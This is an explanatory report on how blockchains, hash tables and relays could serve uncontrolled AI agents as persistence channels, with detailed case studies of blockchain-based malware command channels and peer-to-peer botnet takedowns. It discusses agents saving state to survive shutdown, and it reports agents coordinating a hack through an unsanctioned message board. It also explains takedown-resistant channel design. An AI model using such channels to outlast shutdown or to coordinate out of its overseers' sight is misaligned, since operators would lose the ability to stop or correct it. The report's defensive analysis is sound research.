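# Decentralized Ledgers and Relays as Persistence Channels for Uncontrolled AI Agents

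## What a persistence channel is and what an AI agent would use it for

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A persistence channel is any place outside the agent's own run where it can leave data that a later run, or another agent, can read. Examples include a shared folder, a public web page and a comment under a video. Most such places have an owner who can delete what the agent left, but no single company can delete everything on blockchains, peer-to-peer networks or message relays. Criminals have used these systems for years to keep control of infected computers.

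An uncontrolled agent is one that acts outside the limits its developer set, or that its operator can no longer stop. If an operator finds an agent acting outside those limits and ends the run, the process stops and the text the model was working from is lost, but anything the agent wrote elsewhere remains. This material, called the agent's state, can include notes, a plan, passwords or, in the extreme case, a copy of the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that determines how the model behaves. Because text on a blockchain does not run, it has an effect only if a model running somewhere finds it, acts on it, and still has the access that the plan requires.

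### Keeping state, coordinating, resisting shutdown

An uncontrolled agent could use a persistence channel to keep its state from one run to the next, coordinate with other agents, and resist shutdown. Each use requires different properties of the channel.

To keep state, an agent needs storage that lasts and a way for later runs to find it. A new run of a model starts with whatever its operator's software gives it. If those instructions don't say where the old notes are, the notes can go unread even when thousands of machines hold copies, unless the new run happens to search for them and recognizes them.

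Coordination needs less permanence, because messages only have to arrive while the other agents are still running. A channel that keeps them for a day may be enough. Coordination is also the use with a documented case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Such arrangements may outlast the agents that began them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, lists this as a risk factor wherever agents coordinate informally. The framework describes agents taking over the infrastructure they run on as theoretically possible but not yet observed at scale.

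Resisting shutdown is the hardest of these to get from a channel, since stored data cannot keep a process running. At most, the channel can hold what a replacement would need to carry on, and the replacement has to run on hardware outside the operator's control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines AI and cryptocurrency, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of the combination and treats which of these threats are realistic as an open research question.

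### How ledgers, gateways, hash tables and relays work

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, called nodes. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga et al., 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how entries are added. A user signs a transaction with a private key, a secret number that only the user should hold, and sends it to the network. A node gathers transactions into a block and publishes it, and the other nodes check the block and add it to their copies. Each block also contains a hash of the previous block, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of that block changes. Editing an old entry would therefore break the link to the next block, and other nodes would detect the change.

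Most transactions move cryptocurrency, but a transaction can carry other data, and some people only want to post something publicly and permanently. Anyone can do this on a permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum. Users can add entries to the ledger but not remove them, so a user who wants to correct an entry adds a later one.

Yaga and colleagues warn that the usual word for this, "immutable", is not strictly true. Two versions of the newest blocks sometimes compete, and the network drops one of them. An attacker who controlled most of the resources used to produce blocks could rewrite older history, at great expense. Users can also agree to change the rules. In 2016 most Ethereum users moved to a new version of the chain that returned $50 million an attacker had taken, but a minority kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, so the original record still exists. Users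 are unlikely to organize a similar effort over a few paragraphs of an agent's notes.

Some blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, together with the data those programs manage. The nodes run the program, and on a public chain the user who asks it to change something pays a fee. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025), a Google report on North Korean hackers who kept malware in smart contracts, explains that reading is free and leaves no visible record on the chain because a read-only request creates no transaction. The hackers changed one contract more than 20 times in four months, at an average of $1.37 per update. A contract's owner can usually change what it returns, but outsiders cannot take it down. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) warns that an agent's harmful contracts would likewise stay on the chain, whether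 the harm came from a bug or from intent.

Reading a blockchain still requires a node, and few users run one. Most instead use an RPC gateway (RPC stands for "remote procedure call", a way for one program to request work from another over a network). *Nodes as a service*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, explains that a company runs the nodes and gives the customer an access key that lets the customer's software read from and write to the blockchain. Running nodes oneself takes storage, bandwidth and engineering time. According to the page, a gateway centralizes part of a product that may have appealed to users because it was decentralized.

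Both hacking groups that Kojusner and colleagues discuss reached the blockchain through companies that can watch traffic, block it and suspend accounts, which gives defenders a way to intervene. The alternative is to run a full node, which is slow to set up and leaves a hardware and network footprint that investigators can trace. However, when Google contacted these companies, some acted quickly and others did not respond. Customers can easily switch providers, so one company's refusal to serve them achieves little until its competitors refuse as well.

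A distributed hash table, or DHT, solves a different problem, which is how to find something without a central index. *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) specifies the one used by the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Every node has a random 160-bit identifier, and every file has an identifier of the same length. The distance between two identifiers is their "exclusive or", the binary number with a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Earlier bits count for more in this number, so identifiers that begin alike are close. With four-bit identifiers, for example, the distance from 1011 to 1001 is 0010, or 2, while the distance from 1011 to 0011 is 1000, or 8.

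To find a file, a node queries the nodes it knows whose identifiers are closest to the file's. Each replies with either the file's entry or contact details for nodes that are closer still. The search repeats until it finds no closer nodes. No node needs a complete list of the others, because each keeps many contacts near its own identifier and only a few far away. BitTorrent's table holds the network addresses of computers that are sharing the file, and the file itself stays on those computers. A new node needs at least one working contact before it can search.

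A relay is simpler than a ledger. It is a server that accepts messages and passes them on, and the best-known current design is Nostr, a protocol for social networking. According to *nostr*, its founding description, a user signs each post with a private key and sends it to several relays, and readers ask several relays for posts signed by that user. Relays do not exchange messages with one another, so two users who share no relay cannot communicate. Any relay can refuse a user, reject large files or charge a fee, but the user can go on publishing elsewhere under the same key. Relays may or may not keep the messages they receive, according to *What are Nostr Relays?*, a beginners' guide from nostr.how. Nostr makes it easy to move from one server to another, but this is a weaker form of persistence than a ledger with a copy on every full node.

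### Why takedowns aim at servers and domain names

Most of the evidence on how well such channels withstand determined opponents comes from botnets, which are sets of infected machines controlled by one operator. The operator sends them instructions through a system called command and control, or C2. In the simplest version, each infected machine contacts a server for instructions. The malware usually finds that server through a domain name, so the operator can move to a new server without first contacting every machine.

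A takedown cuts the operator off from the infected machines. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis et al., 2013) explains that defenders target C2 because the infected machines can number in the millions, are of every kind, and are hopeless to keep clean one by one. A set of domain names is a far smaller target. In the 2009 takedown of the Mariposa botnet, which had about 600,000 machines, domain registrars helped defenders seize the names. The machines then reported to a sinkhole, a server the defenders controlled. Seizing servers without the names works less well. After McColo, a hosting company popular with criminals, went offline, spam fell by as much as two thirds, then climbed back as botnets moved to other hosts.

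Nadji and colleagues judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of 45 botnets active at the time through domain names alone. The figure is old and is of little use for judging malware built since then to avoid that weakness, but police still target domains. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (June 2026) reported that an international operation had neutralized 326 servers and 142 domains in one week.

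One way operators have tried to get around this is the dead drop. MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* (2020), an entry in a public catalog of attackers' techniques, describes how the attacker posts the current address of the real server on a legitimate website, where infected machines look it up. Visits to a popular site attract little attention, and the attacker can change the address at any time, but police can still seize the server. In a variant that MITRE ATT&CK lists separately as one-way communication, the public site holds the commands themselves and the machines send no reply through it. Writing those commands to a blockchain leaves police little of what they have traditionally seized, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Aeternum Botnet Shifts Command Control to Polygon Blockchain* reports of one recent case. The gateways remain, because the infected machines still have to read the chain.

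### Three meanings of "censorship-resistant"

Writers often call these systems censorship-resistant, which may mean that nobody can delete the data, that nobody can block access to it, or that nobody can identify who posted it. A system may have one of these properties without the others.

Take a university that records its diplomas on a public blockchain, under an address it announces on its own website, and lets employers check them through one gateway company. Nobody can delete a diploma. The gateway company can shut employers out tomorrow, and everybody knows who wrote the records. (A permissioned blockchain, which only approved members may maintain, looks like an even plainer example and is in fact a worse one. Yaga and colleagues point out that its owners can replace as many blocks as they like.)

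Anonymity is the weakest of the three claims. People can open accounts on a public blockchain without showing identification, but everyone can see what an account does, and fees must be paid in cryptocurrency that somebody had to obtain. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* treats the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money as places of control that an agent might learn to evade. When a computer adds an entry about itself to BitTorrent's DHT, the entry contains its network address. A Nostr relay may require an email address or a phone number before it accepts posts. Investigators tracing an AI agent are looking for an account and a machine as much as for a person, because whoever runs that machine can switch the agent off.

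A persistence channel is not necessarily secret. Allen and colleagues note that blockchains do not by themselves keep anything confidential. Defenders can read an agent's unencrypted notes as easily as another agent can. If the agent encrypts them, it must also keep the key somewhere that survives, which is a smaller version of the same storage problem.

### Where the comparison with botnets stops

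A botnet has a human operator who can start again after a takedown. It runs on hijacked machines, whose owners pay for the electricity. The program on each machine is small and carries out simple commands.

An agent can plan only while its model is running on suitable hardware that somebody pays for or has failed to guard. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) imagines agents on blockchains earning money and spending it on computing and storage. An agent that runs out of money stops, although anyone willing to pay could start it again. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) points to markets that sell computing power without requiring an account or a company's consent, and to an experiment called Spore.fun in which agents ran on such infrastructure. Both papers speculate about where the technology could lead, and Allen and colleagues judge that AI and cryptocurrency are still at a very early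 stage of meaningful integration.

This difference changes what defenders should target. They attack a botnet's C2 because they cannot clean a million strangers' computers. When an agent runs in its developer's own data center, the developer can end the run directly but nobody can shut down the ledger, so an indestructible channel adds little to the agent's staying power. The channel would add more in a case much closer to a botnet, where the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, and copies are running on machines whose owners do not know or do not care.

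Even there, agents only partly resemble malware. Malware handles a command as its code specifies, while a model can work from ordinary prose. Agents therefore don't need a command format agreed in advance, but a later run may misread or ignore the notes it finds.

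## How malware reads commands from public blockchains

Malware that takes its instructions from a public blockchain usually works the same way. The operator pays a fee to write a short entry to the chain. Software on an infected computer, or a script on a hijacked web page, requests the entry from an RPC gateway. It then carries out the instruction or, more often, connects to an ordinary server whose address is in the entry. If defenders block that server, the operator replaces the entry, and machines that check afterward get the new address.

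Malware operators differ in how much they store on the blockchain and how much they leave on servers that a hosting company or the police can shut down. This matters for AI agents too, because a record that nobody can delete is of little use to an agent if everything the record points to is gone.

### EtherHiding, from 2023

Security researchers call the technique EtherHiding. Guardio Labs' *EtherHiding* first described it publicly in October 2023, using a campaign named ClearFake as its example. Attackers broke into websites that ran WordPress, a common publishing program, and added a small script. Visitors then saw a convincing notice telling them to update their browser. The "update" was an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other valuable data from the victim's computer.

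The script on the hijacked page fetched the next piece of code from elsewhere instead of containing the notice itself, so the attackers could change the campaign without breaking into every site again. They first kept that code on Cloudflare's hosting service. After Cloudflare blocked their accounts, they moved it to a smart contract on what is now BNB Smart Chain, the blockchain of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

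Because the chain is public, Guardio could trace the attackers' activity on it. The attackers created the contract on September 9, 2023, and their first entry contained only the word "test". Later entries held a few lines of script that loaded more code from a web domain. The attackers changed the domain almost every day and used at least 30. Each change cost between 2 and 60 cents. In 14 days Guardio detected more than 500 hijacked sites.

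BscScan, the chain's official lookup site, showed a phishing warning on the contract's address. The warning did not help victims, who did not know their browsers were reading a blockchain, and the contract kept returning the script. Guardio concluded that there was apparently no way to stop it. That was true of the contract, but the attackers kept losing domains, and the fake notice still came from the same Russian-based server address as before the move. The move gave the attackers a quick way to send victims to a new domain each time defenders blocked the old one.

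Within four months, a conventional botnet was using the technique. In *Smargaft Harnesses EtherHiding for Stealthy C2 Hosting*, Alex.Turing and Acey9 (2024) described a network of infected machines that flooded targets with traffic and used contracts on the same blockchain for its C2. They considered this a highly advanced and rare way to protect a botnet's servers.

### Google's two reports of October 2025

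On October 16, 2025, Google published reports on two groups that used EtherHiding: a criminal group it calls UNC5142 and a North Korean group it calls UNC5342.

*New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) covers the activity of UNC5142, the group behind ClearFake, from late 2023. By June 2025, Google had found about 14,000 web pages containing script consistent with the group's work. The pages led visitors to several infostealers, and the group may have been distributing the malware for other criminals.

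The report also explains how the group could keep making changes even though nobody can alter a contract's program code after publishing it. The program can manage data, and its author can allow one particular account to replace that data. In May 2024 the group used a single contract. By November it had divided the work among three, following a pattern that legitimate developers use for software they expect to update. The hijacked pages always started from the same contract, but the web address of the fake notice was stored in another, where the group could replace it cheaply, so one transaction could redirect visitors on thousands of pages.

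A typical update cost between $0.25 and $1.50. On the day the group set up its main contracts, it put about $66 of cryptocurrency into the wallet, or account, that paid the fees. Magee and colleagues write that a wallet's initial funding covers several hundred updates, but this is true only near the bottom of their price range: $66 pays for 264 updates at $0.25 and 44 at $1.50. Even 44 would have lasted a long time at the pace they observed. From December 2024 to the end of May 2025 the group changed its lures and malware about once a month, and at times every two weeks. (The web pages seem to have turned over faster. Magee and colleagues list more than 25 hosting addresses for April 2025 alone.)

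In February 2025 the group built a second set of contracts and funded it with about $152. It used both sets in early March but rarely updated the newer one after that. Google could not tell whether the second set was a reserve, a place to test new lures, or extra capacity for a busy period.

Much of the operation stayed off the blockchain. The group put its fake notices on Cloudflare Pages, although Cloudflare had shut down its earlier hosting on another service. It usually kept the malware on the file-hosting sites GitHub and MediaFire, and sometimes on its own servers. The victim also had to fall for the notice and run a command. The contracts were still available, but Google saw no updates to them after July 23, 2025, and no activity from the group after that month. Google does not know whether the group paused or changed its methods.

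UNC5342 stored more on public blockchains. According to Kojusner and colleagues, it had used EtherHiding since February 2025 and was the first state-backed group that Google had seen do so. Its members posed as recruiters and offered jobs to software developers, especially in cryptocurrency. During a fake interview, the candidate downloaded coding-test files that contained malware. The malware read a contract on BNB Smart Chain to obtain a program that Google calls JADESNOW. JADESNOW then read data attached to Ethereum transactions to obtain a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer.

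The North Korean group stored working malware on the blockchain, whereas UNC5142 mostly stored addresses and short scripts there. The contract's first four months of updates still cost only about $30 in total. Kojusner and colleagues found the use of two blockchains unusual and suggested that separate North Korean teams might be responsible for different parts of the attack. Moving from Ethereum to BNB Smart Chain also lowered the fees and made the attack harder to analyze.

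Once installed, however, the backdoor contacted an ordinary C2 server and waited for commands. Another component collected passwords and cryptocurrency credentials and sent them to a server and a private Telegram chat. The attackers used the blockchain to deliver the malware, but they spied and stole over conventional connections.

### Aeternum, a botnet kit on Polygon

By the end of 2025 criminals could buy this kind of system ready-made. According to The Hacker News, the security company Outpost24 revealed in December 2025 that a seller using the name LenAI was advertising a product called Aeternum on underground forums. A control panel and a configured copy of the malware cost $200, and the full source code with updates cost $4,000. LenAI later offered the whole project to a single buyer for $10,000, citing a lack of time to support it. These are asking prices and don't show how many people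 paid.

Qrator Labs' *Exploring Aeternum C2* (2026) describes the product from the seller's documentation and screenshots. The operator uses the panel to choose a command and a file's web address, and writes both to a contract on the Polygon blockchain. Infected machines check for new commands through more than 50 gateways. The seller says every online machine receives a command within two to three minutes. Qrator Labs adds that $1 of Polygon's currency pays for 100 to 150 commands, but doesn't say whether it measured this or took it from the seller. If the figure is right, a command costs a cent or less, under a hundredth of what the North Korean group paid for an update.

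Qrator Labs, which sells protection against botnet traffic floods, contrasted Aeternum with Glupteba, an older botnet that used Bitcoin only as a backup. In Aeternum, it wrote, "There are no traditional servers in the loop." That may be accurate for how commands travel, but analysis of malware samples suggests it is not accurate for what happens after they arrive.

The most detailed analysis is *The Permanent Threat*, published in August 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It covers three programs. The Aeternum loader, which installs other malware, read commands from 22 contracts. One reply carried 266 bytes of data instructing every infected machine to download a file from GitHub. The file was a clean copy of PuTTY, a legitimate tool for logging in to remote computers, and Unit 42 thinks the operator was running a test. The loader also downloaded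 a malicious file from GitHub that gathered information about the computer and sent it out through Telegram.

Another program came bundled with a cryptocurrency miner and a remote-control tool. Its contract returned the address of a page on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, where the operator kept the miner's settings. The program sent the data it collected to an ordinary server. The remaining program, written in Python, used a contract only to find new C2 domains if defenders took down the old ones, which is similar to how Glupteba used the blockchain.

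Unit 42 could read the loader's commands because anyone who saw a message and knew which contract it came from had enough information to decrypt it. Some other samples didn't encrypt their commands.

The Hacker News reports that an earlier study of Aeternum by the research group Ctrl Alt Intel also found that the contract returns an encrypted command, which the infected machine decodes and runs. Two technical analyses therefore support the seller's account of the basic mechanism, but the delay of two to three minutes is still only the seller's claim. Palo Alto Networks' security product had recorded more than 29,000 detections by June 4, 2026. One infected computer can cause many detections, so this figure doesn't measure the size of the botnet.

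### Void and its faster direct mode

Qrator Labs' *Void Botnet uses Ethereum smart contracts for seizure-resistant C2* (2026) describes a rival seller's product that appeared in March 2026. Void cost $600, plus $50 for each build of the malware. The operator can send commands through Ethereum or a web panel, and switch between them by updating a contract. Infected machines pick up commands from Ethereum within three to five minutes, and complete tasks in under thirty seconds when connected directly to the panel.

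Both times come from the seller's material, which is also the only source of information about how well Void works. It includes a demonstration with 23 machines. A task sent to all 23 succeeded on 14 and failed on two, and the other seven had no reported result. A different task succeeded on 17. The demonstration is evidence that the seller had a working product, but it does not show that anyone had used Void against real victims.

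Void lets an operator open a live session on an infected computer and type commands into it. This would be nearly unusable with a wait of several minutes after each line, so the seller offers a direct mode that uses an ordinary server. The server is faster, but police can seize it. If they do, the contract can direct the infected computers elsewhere.

The published figures for the five operations have quite different foundations:

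| Operation | Blockchain | Published cost | Published delay | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearFake, 2023 | BNB Smart Chain | $0.02–$0.60 per update | None | Transaction records, analyzed by Guardio Labs |
| UNC5142, 2024–25 | BNB Smart Chain | $0.25–$1.50 per update | None | Transaction records, analyzed by Magee and colleagues |
| UNC5342, 2025 | BNB Smart Chain and Ethereum | $1.37 per update on average | None | Transaction records, analyzed by Kojusner and colleagues |
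| Aeternum | Polygon | $200 or $4,000 to buy; $1 per 100–150 commands | 2–3 minutes | Prices and delay from the seller; Qrator Labs gives no origin for the cost of commands |
| Void | Ethereum | $600 to buy, plus $50 per build | 3–5 minutes; under 30 seconds in direct mode | The seller, as reported by Qrator Labs |

Two apparently unrelated products appeared within weeks of each other, which Qrator Labs took as a sign that criminals were becoming more interested in the method. Two advertisements are weak evidence of a trend, but later reports support the claim. In August 2026, *Six npm Packages Read C2 Addresses From Ethereum Wallet* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on malicious packages in npm, a public library of code that programmers build into their own software. *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (Chainalysis, 2026) counted more than 15 campaigns that used similar methods to store malware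 on blockchains.

By November, *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026) was describing a general shift in malware away from central servers and fixed domains, toward networks that eliminate single points of failure. The cases above show the move away from central servers and fixed domains more clearly than the elimination of single points of failure. UNC5142, UNC5342 and the Aeternum operators all still had conventional servers or accounts whose loss would have interrupted their work.

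### Small messages, slow delivery and no free reply

A 266-byte message is about as long as two English sentences. That is enough for malware because the program on the victim's computer already contains the code for each command, so the message only has to name a command and, usually, a web address. The North Korean group stored larger entries, putting whole scripts on Ethereum and sometimes splitting one across several transactions. Even those scripts are tiny compared with an AI model's weights, while an agent's brief instructions are closer in size to what criminals have stored.

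A delay of a few minutes hardly matters when the command is to download a file. Part of the delay occurs because infected machines check the contract at intervals instead of holding a connection open. Checking more often would send more traffic to the gateways, where defenders can look for it.

Replying is harder because writing to a contract, unlike reading one, requires a private key and money for the fee. In the cases above, the infected machines only read from the chain and sent any replies over the ordinary internet. An Aeternum operator who wants to know which machines are still infected has to order them to contact a web address, and have a server or online service ready to record the visits. If agents tried to coordinate through a contract, any number of them could read a notice for free, but each would need access to a funded account to reply on the chain.

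### What the permanent record gives to investigators

When an operator replaces the address in a contract, infected machines receive the new one, but the chain's history keeps the old address, the time of the change, and the account that paid for it. Guardio could therefore read the ClearFake attackers' first test and see that the account behind the contract dated from June 2022, more than a year before the attack.

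Google used the same kind of evidence to connect UNC5142's two sets of contracts. The two sets had identical code when the group created them, and the wallets that ran them had received money from the same intermediary account, which had links to the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. Magee and colleagues warn that money from a busy exchange's account is weak evidence on its own, because so many customers use it. But the shared account, the matching code and the timing of the transactions together made it highly likely that both sets had a single owner.

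Unit 42 found that all three Aeternum programs called the same function in their contracts, which it could use to recognize related malware. It also traced updates to an account associated with LenAI and saw a new C2 domain appear there. Because the blockchain keeps the permanent record that the seller advertises, researchers can also look up the malware's past servers.

The blockchain records what the operator wrote and when, but not which machines read it, because reading creates no transaction. Read requests are visible only to the gateways and the networks in between. If an AI agent left a note in a contract, an investigator who found the contract could learn from the chain when the agent wrote the note and which account paid, but not whether another agent had read it.

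### How the criminals compare with a 2019 forecast

Researchers studied botnets controlled through blockchains well before EtherHiding. Academic prototypes showed that the idea could work, and *Zombiecoin 2.0*, which reports successful tests over the Bitcoin network, predicted that botnet operators would adopt it in the near future. Böck, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2019) were more skeptical. In *Assessing the Threat of Blockchain-based Botnets*, they reviewed existing proposals, looked for limitations that any such botnet would have, and tested how easily defenders could detect one. They concluded that blockchains had real drawbacks as a control channel but that, as a backup, they would make it practically futile to try to suppress a botnet's communications. Defenders should therefore put more effort into finding and cleaning infected machines, either on the machines themselves or at their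 internet router.

The forecast that blockchains would serve as a backup channel soon came true. Security Affairs' *A Cryptomining botnet abuses Bitcoin blockchain transactions as C2 backup mechanism* reports a case, discovered by the internet company Akamai, in which criminals hid the addresses of reserve servers in Bitcoin transactions. Glupteba and the Python program that Unit 42 examined did much the same. Void's seller also presents the blockchain as slower but more resilient than a direct connection.

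Other criminals used the blockchain as more than a backup. The ClearFake script read it every time a visitor opened a hijacked page, and Aeternum's loader gets its routine commands there. Smart contracts helped make this practical because an operator can change an entry for a dollar or less and machines can read it for free. Yet these operators used the chain mainly for the small task of telling a machine where to go next. They kept using conventional services to store large files, control computers in real time and receive stolen data, which fits Böck and colleagues' view that the blockchain has serious limitations as a channel.

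Their word "futile" is accurate for the record itself, as none of the reports on these cases describes anyone removing a malicious contract. It is less accurate for access to the record, because the criminals generally reached the blockchain through gateway companies, and some of those companies acted when Google contacted them.

The advice to concentrate on infected machines has held up better. Kojusner and colleagues similarly conclude that the most direct way for a company to stop the fake-update attacks is to prevent employees' browsers from downloading dangerous types of file. This works whatever the contract returns, because the attack still needs a program to run on the victim's computer. However, this approach leaves the operator's contracts in place. Qrator Labs points out that even if defenders cleaned every machine infected with Aeternum, the operator could infect new ones and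 control them through the same contracts.

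## How peer-to-peer botnets work and how they were broken

Some botnet operators tried to do without a command server long before EtherHiding. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the operator gives a command to a few infected machines, or bots, and the bots pass it to one another until most of the network has it. Seizing any one machine has almost no effect, because thousands of others hold the same command.

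Defenders still broke several of these networks, usually by joining them. The networks have no server to check who belongs, so they have to let newcomers in, and researchers and police can pose as newcomers.

### Peer lists and signed commands

In *SoK*, a 2013 study of the peer-to-peer botnets then active, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues found that all the recent ones spread commands by gossip, in which each bot contacts its neighbors at intervals and exchanges anything new. Sality bots did this every 40 minutes, and bots in the second version of ZeroAccess did it about every four minutes.

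A bot cannot depend on a fixed set of neighbors, because people switch off infected computers, clean them, or connect from a new address. Each bot therefore keeps a peer list, which holds the addresses of other bots, and replaces bots that stop responding with new ones it learns about from its neighbors. Bots also have to accept contact from unknown machines, because newly infected machines, up to 25,000 a day in the Zeus botnet, are unknown to every bot they contact. A central authority could verify new members, but it would give defenders the kind of target that the operator wanted to avoid.

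Many bots run on home and office computers behind a router or firewall that allows outgoing connections but blocks incoming ones. In most of the botnets that Rossow and colleagues measured, 60 to 87 percent of the machines they found could not be reached from outside. These bots have to start the connection themselves, and they rely on the minority that can accept it.

Botnet operators sign each command with a private key, and the bots check the signature, which prevents outsiders from taking over the botnet by sending their own commands. By late 2012 every active family of peer-to-peer botnets did this. The peer lists that bots exchange are harder to protect because every bot has to be able to send one. Gibb (2013), in *Lessons learned*, a talk on Symantec's operation against ZeroAccess, noted that ZeroAccess bots checked signatures on program files but not on lists of addresses. Defenders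 could therefore tell the bots which peers to contact, even though they could not give them orders.

### Storm, 2007–2008

Storm, which spread by email from the end of 2006, used a distributed hash table instead of gossip. The table belonged to Overnet, a file-sharing network that also had ordinary users. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) explains how the bots used the table to find a control machine, which sent them commands. Each day had 32 possible search terms, or keys. A bot calculated one from the date and a random number, then looked it up. The operators could calculate the same keys, so they posted entries under them in advance that led bots to the control machine. They had to repost the entries in this dead drop from time to time because members kept leaving the network.

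The researchers ran a copy of Storm on a closely controlled computer, recorded the key it searched for, reset the computer, and repeated this until they had all 32. They could also collect the keys for future days by setting the computer's clock forward.

Researchers could give only a range for the size of the Storm botnet. The lower bound was the 5,000 to 6,000 machines a day that posted entries only Storm would post, and the upper bound was the 45,000 to 80,000 machines of all kinds on Overnet at any one time. From October 2007, newer versions of Storm moved to a separate network with no ordinary users, where the researchers counted 5,000 to 40,000 bots online at once.

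Holz and colleagues tried two ways of cutting the bots off from their commands. The first was to surround a key with fake members of the network so that every search for it would end at a machine they controlled. This failed because Overnet spread copies of an entry widely instead of keeping them close to the key. (Rossow and colleagues later credited this method with cutting off Storm's bots, but Holz and colleagues reported that it did not work.) The second method was to flood a key with fake entries. Within minutes, an ordinary search returned almost none of the operators' entries, although a much slower search that queried every machine could still find them. The operators' entries came back when the flooding stopped.

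This was a university experiment, and the researchers did not try to keep Storm offline. Storm later disappeared, but researchers believe that Waledac, which appeared in December 2008, succeeded it, and that Kelihos succeeded Waledac in late 2010.

### Crawlers, sensors and unreliable counts

To map a peer-to-peer botnet, defenders first use a crawler. This program takes a few bots' addresses from a copy of the malware, requests each bot's peer list, and repeats the process with the bots on those lists until it finds no new ones. A crawler cannot contact bots behind a router or firewall, and it may miss them entirely if other bots leave them off their lists.

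Defenders solve much of this problem with a sensor, a computer that joins the botnet, gets onto as many peer lists as possible and waits. Bots regularly check that the peers on their lists are still online, so even bots that nobody can reach from outside eventually contact the sensor.

In November 2012, Rossow and colleagues crawled 11 botnets from four families for 24 hours and ran sensors in seven of them. They also tested, on a small scale, whether defenders could redirect each family's bots to a sinkhole. The table shows one botnet from each family.

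| Botnet | Addresses the crawler found | Addresses that answered the crawler | Addresses that contacted the sensor | Judgment on sinkholing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 | Extremely resilient |
| Zeus, peer-to-peer version | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 | Only temporary while the backup channels work |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (largest of four networks) | 350,436 | 88,804 | 443,039 | Feasible |
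| Kelihos, version 3 | 15,017 | 1,877 | No sensor | Relatively easy, with constant tracking |

No botnet family could prevent crawling, although Zeus slowed it by blocking any address that sent requests too often. The larger problem was accuracy. For the two Sality networks, the sensor counted 111 and 113 times as many addresses as had answered the crawler, so a crawl alone could have underestimated Sality's size by a factor of more than 100.

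That factor applies only to Sality, and only to the addresses that responded to the crawler. Compared with all the addresses the crawler found, including those that did not respond, the sensor's count was 41 to 45 times as high for Sality but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for ZeroAccess, whose peer lists included machines that outsiders could not reach. The ratio differs so much between the two botnets that no single correction would fix older estimates.

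Sensors have a different bias, because they count addresses instead of machines. They can count one machine several times, since internet providers often give customers new addresses and people carry laptops between networks. Each Zeus bot had a fixed identifier, and on an average day 19 percent of these identifiers appeared at more than one address. On one day the count of identifiers leveled off near 140,000 while the count of addresses kept climbing. Sensors can also undercount, since several infected computers in an office may share one address.

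### How defenders redirect the bots

To sinkhole a peer-to-peer botnet, defenders get their own servers onto as many peer lists as they can and then replace the other entries with useless ones. If this works, each bot can reach only the defenders' servers, which become the center of the network. The defenders can then record which machines are infected so that internet providers can warn the owners. Defenders can also break the links between bots, but Rossow and colleagues regarded this as a last resort because it also cuts the defenders off from the bots.

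Two of the four families, Sality and Zeus, held up well against sinkholing. Sality bots scored each neighbor on how reliably it answered, recommended only neighbors with high scores, and did not let newcomers displace those neighbors. The researchers' machines earned high scores by behaving like good bots, but could not displace enough of the real ones. Zeus bots were easier to redirect at first, but a bot that had received no update for seven days turned to backup channels, including a list of 1,000 domain names that changed every week, and could use them to reconnect with the operators.

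ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived families, but its age was poor evidence of a strong design, because the researchers' prototype could completely overwrite its bots' peer lists. It may have lasted because nobody had yet seriously tried to sinkhole it.

Kelihos returned in new versions after defenders took over its bots but left its operators free. Researchers sinkholed the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012 by manipulating peer lists. A third version followed with effectively the same protocol, and Rossow and colleagues expected the same attack to work again. According to the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that helps with such operations, the US Department of Justice announced on April 10, 2017, that it had taken Kelihos down and arrested the suspected operator.

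### ZeroAccess, 2013–2015

ZeroAccess made most of its money from click fraud. Infected computers opened online advertisements, and advertisers paid for the visits as if people had made them. Gibb counted between 1.6 and 1.8 million infected machines on an average day in May 2013.

The security company Symantec had been studying how to sinkhole the botnet since March. On June 29, while Symantec was still testing its plan, the operators began distributing an update that fixed the weakness. Symantec thought a research report published in May might have prompted the update. It did not name the report, but Rossow and colleagues had presented their paper that month, deliberately leaving out details that operators could use directly.

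The update reached one of the two main networks. Symantec began sinkholing the other in mid-July, and over the following week it controlled a daily average of about 460,000 of roughly 797,000 bots. It announced that it had detached over half a million, slightly more than the 495,610 that Gibb gives for the best single day. By either count, a private company had taken more than half of one network from its operators without seizing a server. The operators still controlled the rest of that network and the one they had repaired.

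The next attack, in December 2013, targeted the ordinary servers that sent the bots instructions for click fraud. It did not target the peer-to-peer network, which the bots used to receive programs and settings. Microsoft (2013) sued the unknown operators, and a federal court in Texas authorized it to block traffic between computers in the United States and 18 server addresses. The company also took control of 49 domains. Europol coordinated searches and seizures of the servers by police in five European countries.

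Brett Stone-Gross, a researcher at Dell SecureWorks, pointed out in Krebs on Security's *Europol, Microsoft Kneecap Click-Fraud Botnet* (2013) that the operators could restart the click fraud by sending new settings through the peer-to-peer network. They did so within a day. Germany's federal police quickly tracked down the new servers, which were offline by the next morning. The operators then sent the bots one more file, containing the words "WHITE FLAG".

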